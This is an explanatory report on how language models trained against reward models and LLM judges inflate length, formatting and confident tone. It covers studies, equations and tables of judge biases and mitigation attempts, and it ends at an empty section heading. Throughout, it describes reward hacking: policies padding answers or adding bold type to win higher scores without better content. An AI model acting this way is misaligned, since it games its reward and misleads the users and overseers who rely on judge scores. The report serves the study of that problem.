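# How language models exploit length, formatting and style when trained against model judges

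## What does it mean to train a model against a judge?

Training a language model against a judge means having a second model score its answers, then adjusting the first model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers of chat assistants rely on this method for tasks that have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot judge whether a letter of condolence is good. Human graders can, but they are slow and expensive, so a model usually does the grading. If that model gives higher marks to answers that are long, heavily formatted or confident, training will produce more answers with those features, whether or not the answers get better.

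The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through rewards instead of copying correct examples. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards into three kinds: scores from a model trained on preferences, rules that a program can check, and scores from a general language model acting as judge. The term *model judge* covers both kinds of scoring model. Yang and colleagues also note that the policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but typically receives a reward only once, at the end. A single score for the whole answer doesn't indicate whether the facts, the headings or the cheerful opening earned it.

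### From preferences to a score

A *reward model* is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The labels come from different sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in this kind of training, used human choices between answers to web questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and synthetic pairs in which a model was told to be unhelpful in one of the two answers.

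The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances.

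To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add an output that gives a single score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, regardless of why the labeller chose it. If labellers chose the longer answer slightly more than half the time, for good reasons or bad, a reward model that adds a little to the score for length will fit the data better than one that does not.

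An *LLM judge* needs no preference pairs of its own because it is a general language model given a grading instruction. Lambert (2025) reprints a well-known example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. Under this instruction, the judge should consider depth and level of detail, among other things, but should not let length influence the verdict. More detail takes more words, so the two demands are in tension. Other developers give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the specific prompt.

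Training then has to turn the judge's verdict into a reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers from 0 to 9. To capture finer distinctions, they used the expected score, which multiplies each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it and adds the results. If a judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4.

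### What the training maximises

With a score in hand, the standard objective is short. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is the *KL penalty*, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before reinforcement learning. A larger $\beta$ penalizes drift more strongly. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

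Rafailov and colleagues also show that the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose two answers have the same content, but the judge gives one an extra 0.1 for its appearance. At the optimum, the odds in favour of that answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. This factor is about 12 with $\beta = 0.04$, the standard setting of Singhal and colleagues, and 2.3 with their stricter setting of 0.12. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so these figures indicate the strength of the incentive rather than predict the outcome. The penalty depends only on distance from the original model, not on the quality of the answers, and some developers leave it out. Liu and colleagues did so by default, having seen no better performance with it.

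Four methods recur in the research.

- *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) compares each answer's reward with what a second network predicted, and makes better-than-predicted choices more likely. A cap limits how much a single update can change.
- *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
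- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model as well. It works on the preference pairs directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, under the same KL-penalised objective.
- *Best-of-n* leaves the policy as it is: the system samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Length, formatting and tone

This report covers three kinds of feature in a model's response. *Length* is the number of words or tokens. *Formatting* is visible structure, such as headings, bold type, lists and emojis. *Tone* is how the response is worded, including how confident it sounds, whether it praises the user, and whether it uses stock phrases such as "Certainly!".

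An invented example shows all three. Someone asks whether 91 is a prime number. A plain answer would be:

> No. 91 is 7 × 13.

A long, formatted answer might run:

> Great question! 🎉
>
> **Is 91 a prime number?**
>
> The answer is definitely **no**. Let's break it down:
>
> - **Prime numbers** have only two divisors, 1 and themselves.
> - **91** also has the divisors 7 and 13.
> - **Check:** 7 × 13 = 91 ✅
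>
> **Key takeaway:** 91 is absolutely **not** prime. I hope this helps!

Both are correct, and the second is roughly eight times as long. Some of the extra text can be useful, since a child who has just learned the word "prime" may need the definition and find the steps easier to follow in a list. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to optimise, because longer answers can contain more information. Lambert goes further and argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, so dismissing it as decoration misses much of what this training offers users. The words "definitely" and "absolutely" are harder to justify, because the arithmetic is equally certain without them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats expressed confidence as spurious where factual accuracy is the goal, and notes that reward models still score it as a sign of quality.

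Suppose that GRPO samples four answers to this question, three plain and one formatted, and that the judge gives each plain one 7.0 and the formatted one 7.2. GRPO subtracts the average, 7.05, from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The formatted answer ends up at about +1.7 and each plain one at about −0.6, so the update pushes the model towards formatting. A margin of 0.02 instead of 0.2 would have given the same result, because the division removes the scale. Real samples also differ in content, and those differences affect the update too. But on easy questions, where every answer is right, the judge's slight preference for formatting can be the only signal.

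### The proxy and the thing itself

Training maximises a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the quality people want, which nobody can write down as a formula. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a proxy misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from the true objective. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the intended quality, or while lowering it.

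Some definitions of reward hacking are narrower. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov gave the first formal one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all policies that choose with some randomness, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless as a guide. So a judge that no policy could exploit is not a realistic goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as optimisation that leaves a policy earning less true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, training that pads every answer but leaves readers no worse off is not hacking. The broader usage seems to suit questions of style better, since much of the worry is about padding that looks like progress.

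Experimenters can measure how a proxy reward diverges from the true reward by using a large "gold" model in place of human judgment and training a smaller proxy on its choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study of this design, found that the gold score first rises with KL distance from the starting policy and later declines. A KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given distance, with no measurable gain in the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also considers the amount of preference data. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL distance. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion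 and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the dependence on $M$ is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of KL distance. If the policy moves further than the data supports, it risks optimising the proxy's mistakes.

### Two jobs for a judge

The gold model in these experiments is itself a judge, called the *evaluator*. It measures whether training worked, while a different judge supplies the training reward. Using a separate evaluator can expose a failure that would look like success from the training judge's scores alone. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the training judge's scores kept rising while those of a separate, stronger judge began to fall.

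Checking the training judge against a separate evaluator works only to the extent that the two judges make different errors. Let $q$ be an answer's real quality and $f$ the amount of some feature, say length. Suppose the training judge gives a score of $q + af$ and the evaluator gives $q + bf$, so the gap between them is $(a-b)f$. If both over-reward length at the same rate ($a = b > 0$), the gap is zero however long the answers grow, and both scores can rise while $q$ falls.

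Researchers take some care to evaluate policies with a different judge from the one used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained policies against one of two smaller judges and reserved a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, for evaluation, although one of the training judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used an evaluator from a different family and graded every test answer with both judges every 20 training steps. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant, and so cannot create or remove a divergence between the curves. This holds for a bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score, but a preference for longer answers adds more as the answers grow, so if both judges share it, both curves rise.

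Adding judges helps with the quirks of individual judges, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that it does not help with biases they share. Agreement with people does not prove that judges are right, either. The evaluation panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another, but the study still calls it "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Singhal and colleagues cautioned that their evaluator, a set of simulated annotators, might favour longer responses, and gave more weight to other measures.

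Human raters don't reliably solve the problem either, since many reward models were trained on human preferences. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. A hurried rater may therefore reward the same padding that a model does, while a careful rater may reward the same length because it was useful. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison that holds length and style fixed, or a measure that ignores them, such as whether the facts in the answer are true.

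## Do model judges prefer longer and more formatted answers?

Many model judges prefer longer and more formatted answers, but how strongly depends on the judge and on what the extra words contain. The judges of 2023 and 2024 mostly favoured longer answers, lists and bold type, the last even when the wording was identical. Several judges from 2024 and 2025 still tend to prefer formatted answers, while the 2026 models in the most recent test penalise padding. A preference for length or structure isn't necessarily an error, because people often share it.

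### Pairs that differ in one feature

A well-formatted answer may also have better content, so a judge's ordinary verdicts don't show whether it prefers the formatting itself. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) separated the two by editing answers. They collected answers from seven open models to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. They kept the answers that contained a given feature, such as bold type, and made a second version of each with only that feature removed. They built 200 such pairs for each feature and measured how often a judge preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A judge unaffected by the feature would score close to 50%.

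| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
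| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

The figures are the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the version with the feature. GPT-4 Turbo is an LLM judge, and most of the others are smaller open models built to score or compare answers. Zephyr is a chat model trained with DPO, so researchers can calculate a reward from its probabilities.

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six features. Bold type was the most widely favoured. Six of the seven judges preferred it, four of them in more than 95% of pairs. The judges disagreed about emojis, which Skywork-Critic chose 97% of the time and FsfairX 15%. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of this variation to training data. In the data behind FsfairX, 15.4% of the preferred answers contained exclamation marks, against 15.9% of the rejected ones, and FsfairX chose the version with exclamation marks in only 28.5% of pairs. The difference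 in the training data is only half a point, but the two versions in a test pair differ in nothing else, so even a slight bias could decide the choice.

Retraining a model judge to remove some biases can leave others in place or make them worse. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold was 77.5%, down from 95.5% in FsfairX, but its preference for lists was 84%, up from 68.5%.

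The 50% baseline is most appropriate for bold type, because deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place. Deleting a link removes a source the reader could have followed, and deleting list markers can leave a string of fragments, so a judge may have had some reason to prefer the originals in those cases.

Zhang and colleagues also examined existing votes by people and GPT-4. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words, 20% more than the 160-word average for those they rejected. In about 170,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, an 805-prompt benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge, preferred answers averaged 325 words, 36% more than the 239-word average for rejected ones. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4 usually favoured them more strongly. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

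The two collections contain different prompts and answers, so the gap between 20% and 36% can't be due only to the judges. The question the judge is asked seems to matter too. In a third collection, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the preferred answers were only 13% longer.

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji found that answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found individual cases in which bold type and other polish led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content.

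### When style pulls against correctness

Pairs of answers with identical wording can reveal a preference, but they don't show how often it changes the result when one answer is better. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, tests this with about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with three good answers and three bad ones, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text in Markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and lists. Comparing every good answer with every bad one gives nine verdicts per prompt. The good answer has the more elaborate style in the "Easy" comparisons, and the bad answer does in the "Hard" ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on length or Markdown will do well on Easy and poorly on Hard.

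A little algebra shows what the gap measures. Let $d$ be the lead that a judge would give the good answer on content alone, and let $s > 0$ be a fixed bonus for the more elaborate style. The judge is right on an Easy comparison when $d + s > 0$ and right on a Hard one when $d - s > 0$. Leaving ties aside, the difference between the two accuracies is the share of comparisons in which

$$-s < d < s$$

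These are the cases where the style bonus is larger than the difference between the judge's ratings of the two answers' content, whichever answer it rates higher. A judge with a fixed style bonus can therefore still show almost no gap if it rates the content of the answers very differently.

In 2024, *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a related test from 1,000 pairs of unedited Chatbot Arena answers. In each pair, people had voted against the longer or more heavily formatted answer, so a judge that simply follows length and formatting will fail.

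### Measurements on newer judges

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had people and models judge the same pairs, which avoids the mismatch between collections of votes. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length or list formatting. It then rewrote the result back to a plain version, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten by the same model. The model judges were four reward models and three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs.

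The models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the verbose one in 60.1%. On structure, though, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human voters in only about 15% of pairs, because people usually chose the list as well. The LLM judges disagreed most with people on length and on vagueness, which means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The reward models disagreed most on vagueness and jargon, where they went against the majority more than half the time.

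Some of this preference probably comes from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Across all five features in the study, which also included flattery, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human approval in the edited pairs (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's scores (+0.36).

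The edited pairs also differ slightly in content. In the study's example for length, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, and the long one adds "at least 30 minutes daily" and a remark about the stress hormone cortisol. A judge that prefers the long version may be rewarding the added detail.

*Judging the Judges* separates padding from completeness more cleanly. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length. A judge that favors length alone will choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that favors content will choose it only in the second, where the shorter answer is missing information. A further 50 pairs compared Markdown with plain prose that had the same content. Each judge's score is the share of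 pairs in which it chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter or plainer one. With no ties, a score of +0.76 means that the judge chose the formatted answer 88% of the time.

| Judge | Longer, no new facts | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
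| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

When one answer in a pair was truncated, all five judges recognised the complete one at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded filler. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly penalised it, but preferred Markdown nearly as strongly as the Gemini models did. GPT-4o was close to neutral on both filler and Markdown.

Two human annotators compared 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the model judges chose it 73–97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. By contrast, the voters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study liked lists about as much as the reward models did. The two studies used different pairs, and readers may like a short numbered list in reply to a one-sentence question more than they like Markdown in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had more pairs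 and more voters, so their finding deserves more weight. The claim that people barely care about formatting needs support from a larger study.

The newest measurement is from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026), which used 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each question had two answers that were meant to be correct, one clearer than the other. A model then padded one of the two with relevant but redundant sentences. The judges were instructed to consider level of detail, among other criteria, and to ignore length.

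Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the clearer answer 10 to 19 percentage points less often when it was padded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, chose it 9 points more often. When the less clear answer was padded, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 13 points more often, and the 2026 judges chose it 1 to 4 points less often. Their rate could not fall much further because they rejected that answer almost every time even without the padding.

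So these models reverse the earlier preference for padding, at least when the padding is pure repetition. They did not ignore length as instructed, but the penalty seems defensible because redundant sentences make an answer less clear, and the two answers differed mainly in clarity. Tone had a much larger effect. The clearer answer lost 55 to 77 points with the same five judges when it was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice, although such a rewrite may also make the explanation less clear. Lukassen and colleagues did not vary formatting, and they used the kind of padding that is easiest to recognise. Padding with true but unwanted detail would be a harder test.

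Counting changed verdicts can also understate the effect on training. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing out a verdict. Padding the clearer answer changed 9% of verdicts from one of these models, Jev, but lowered the probability Jev gave that answer by an average of 0.16. If developers use this probability as a reward, the shift affects the policy's reward even when it doesn't change the verdict.

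Recent reward models also still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between score and length of about 0.27 to 0.37 on RewardBench 2, a standard test set, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These correlations don't separate the effect of length from that of content, so some of the higher scores may be deserved. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including length, and found that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, were highly susceptible to several of them.

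### Is the preference an error?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly respond to what length brings with it. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x)$$

$D$ is *desirability*, the probability that the judge will accept the answer on grounds such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. It does not depend on length. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer given the prompt, which Hu and colleagues measure as conditional entropy. $H$ tends to grow as answers get longer.

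To test the idea, they changed one part at a time. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged each altered one against its ordinary answer to the same AlpacaEval prompt, so an unaltered answer would have a win rate of 50%. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Filling answers with broad, unrelated detail pushed the win rate far below that. Asking for detailed answers raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for concise ones cut it to 16.0%. Ten reward models also ranked the detailed answers first, the ordinary ones second and the concise ones last.

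Human judges gave similar verdicts, which suggests that people largely share GPT-4's preference for longer answers. They preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. They preferred the concise answers to the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did.

Even when people and model judges both prefer longer answers, an evaluation should separate that preference from other qualities. Hu and colleagues therefore built *AdapAlpaca*, which compares answers of similar length. Other evaluations instead correct for length by regression after judging. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each prompt, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words, and compared a model's answer with the reference in the same band. With length matched, people preferred the detailed answers 56.0% of the time and GPT-4 preferred them 55.4% of the time.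 Compared with the results without length matching, the detailed answers' lead shrank by about half among people and by about two-thirds with GPT-4. Some of that change may come from the references, since writing to a word count can make an answer worse.

The same method gives a rough idea of how much a model has improved when its answers have also become longer. DPO training lengthened the answers of the largest Tülu 2 model, an open chat model, from 184 words to 267. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points on the ordinary benchmark and by 7.0 points when the reference answers matched its own in length. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on a difference in length.

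The decomposition has weaknesses. A judge that spots a text pasted three times may still miss subtler padding. The expansions in *Judging the Judges* added no new facts, yet Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred them, which an account based on information alone would not predict. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the reader wanted the information. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt about whether a tweet is offensive, for which GPT-4 voted for an essay of several hundred words and people voted for a shorter answer.

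In defence of style, Lambert says that retelling known stories can produce a new bestseller, such as *Sapiens*. He also points to Starling Beta, a 2024 model that its developers trained from an existing chat model using a reward model and PPO. Its answers grew longer and it rose ten places in Chatbot Arena. Lambert thinks the added length helped the people voting.

A concise style can also score well. Lambert attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to a livelier personality and answers more succinct than their rivals'. He also describes a series of models whose scores rose sharply on benchmarks with an LLM judge without a matching rise in Arena, and he names length bias as a common symptom.

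A preference can be a poor training target even if people share it. Suppose that an answer's length is $L = kc + p$, where $c$ is the number of useful points, $k$ is the number of words each point takes, and $p$ is the number of words of padding. If most writers pad very little, length is a good guide to useful content, and a judge that relies on it will usually be right. But a policy can raise $L$ by increasing $p$ alone, which is easier than finding another useful point. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about formatting. They write that even if some of these preferences are human, a policy can satisfy them far more easily than it can improve its content, and their training experiments support this. Wang and colleagues add that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the judge's training data, and that surface features dominate the scores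 of such answers.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that judges comparing answers about images lean towards the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. The study measures this separately from length bias, which it defines as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. The preference was a useful shortcut in the original data, where the more informative answer was wrong in only 32% of pairs and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, the same judges' accuracy dropped to slightly above chance. Training a policy also changes the mix of answers, because a policy rewarded for informative-looking answers will write more of them, including wrong ones.

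## Why do answers grow longer during training?

Answers grow longer mainly because many judges score longer answers higher, and training moves the policy towards whatever scores well. Even a slight preference for length can have a large effect. Some training algorithms also lengthen answers regardless of the judge, because they penalize a bad answer less when it is long. Under some rewards, however, answers shrink, in a few runs almost to nothing.

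### How a slight preference adds up

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the judge's score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see what this does to length, suppose that the reference policy's answers to a prompt have lengths $L$ that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose also that the reward is $r = aL + c$, where $a$ is the reward for each extra token and $c$ covers everything else that the judge responds to. If $c$ is unrelated to length, it multiplies the probability of every length by the same average factor and drops out. The lengths of the trained policy's answers then follow

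$$p^*(L) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{aL}{\beta}\right)$$

Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{aL}{\beta} = -\frac{\big(L - (\mu + a\sigma^2/\beta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

So the new lengths are again normally distributed with the same spread, but their mean has moved from $\mu$ to $\mu + a\sigma^2/\beta$.

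If answers have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60, the reward is 0.002 per token and $\beta = 0.1$, the average answer grows by $0.002 \times 3600 / 0.1 = 72$ tokens, to 272, or 36% longer. The preference that causes this growth is hard to notice. Two answers that differ by 60 tokens differ in reward by 0.12, so under the Bradley-Terry formula a judge with this preference would pick the longer one only 53% of the time.

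The KL penalty cancels half of the reward gained from length. The KL divergence between the two distributions is $72^2/(2 \times 60^2) = 0.72$, so the penalty is $0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.072$, while the longer answers add $0.002 \times 72 = 0.144$ to the reward. The spread of the original answers matters even more than $\beta$, because the increase in length is proportional to the square of their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 30 tokens instead of 60, the average would rise by only 18 tokens.

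The calculation simplifies greatly. Real lengths can't be negative and are often skewed, and a judge's score is unlikely to rise linearly forever. Longer answers also tend to differ in content, so $c$ is usually related to length. Training stops short of the optimum, and most runs cap the number of tokens. If developers drop the penalty, as many now do, $\beta$ is zero and the formula has no finite solution. Length then rises until longer answers stop scoring higher, the answers hit the cap or training ends.

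### How much of the reward comes from length

Singhal and colleagues did the foundational study of this effect in 2023. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (web questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic preferences). Answers grew longer on all three.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
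| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Preference pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

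The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt. For the win rates, simulated annotators compared answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

To find the share of the gain in reward not due to length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket, then averaged those rises, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are short before training and score 1.0, while the other 10 are long and score 2.0. After training, 10 are short and 90 are long, and each kind scores 0.1 more than before. The overall average has risen by 0.9, from 1.1 to 2.0, but answers of the same length have improved by only 0.1, so 11% of the gain is not due to length.

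The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because training lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The share rose to 15%, still a small part of the gain. On Stack, the share is probably high because the answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little to gain by writing more. The method also can't separate padding from useful detail, since both move an answer into a longer bucket.

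In one dataset, the longer answer wins only 56% of the time, yet a reward model trained on it gives scores that closely follow length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data and found that it stayed near zero on most pairs. Where the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. It seems to have learned to favour length from a small set of easy pairs and to have learned little from the rest.

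### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L_{\text{target}}} - 1\right|$$

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As the table shows, this reward did almost as well as the learned reward model on WebGPT and very slightly better on the other two. With this reward, WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length that ordinary training produced.

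Two further experiments suggest that the length-trained policy's results were not only due to the evaluator preferring longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the results were longer than those of the length-trained policy on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, respectively. Training on length without a KL penalty also gave longer answers on those two datasets, but won only 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so a policy that must write more while staying close to its original style learns to be more descriptive. If so, some of the added length was useful. Even so, by this measure, training with the learned reward model gave the policy little that training on length alone could not.

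### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried seven changes to find out which part of training made answers longer. Four were to the PPO stage: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling rewards by their running average and spread, penalizing length, and replacing very long answers with others from the same batch. The other three were to the reward model's training data. One balanced the pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones at any given difference in length. Another added pairs in which an answer to the question asked beats an answer to a different question. The last kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

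| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Deduction for length | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Long answers replaced | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Balanced pairs | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
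| Mismatched pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

Each cell shows the average length in tokens and, in brackets, the win rate against ordinary PPO. A dash means there is no usable result. For the changes to PPO, this is because the reward did not rise during training.

None of the changes to PPO brought answers back to their original length, and all of them ended with a lower reward than ordinary training. Deducting reward for length or replacing long answers often stopped the policy from learning at all, as one would expect if length was the main thing it could learn from the reward model. The stronger KL penalty gives a rough test of the formula above, which predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Tripling $\beta$ should cut growth to a third, but it cut growth from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT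 and made almost no difference on Stack and RLCD.

Balancing the preference data produced both the best and the worst outcomes. On Stack, it removed the correlation between reward and length. The policy trained on this reward wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with the human labels only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted which answer was preferred. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward model is the main source of the growth in length, and the Stack result supports them, since only the preference data had changed.

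### Growth over repeated rounds

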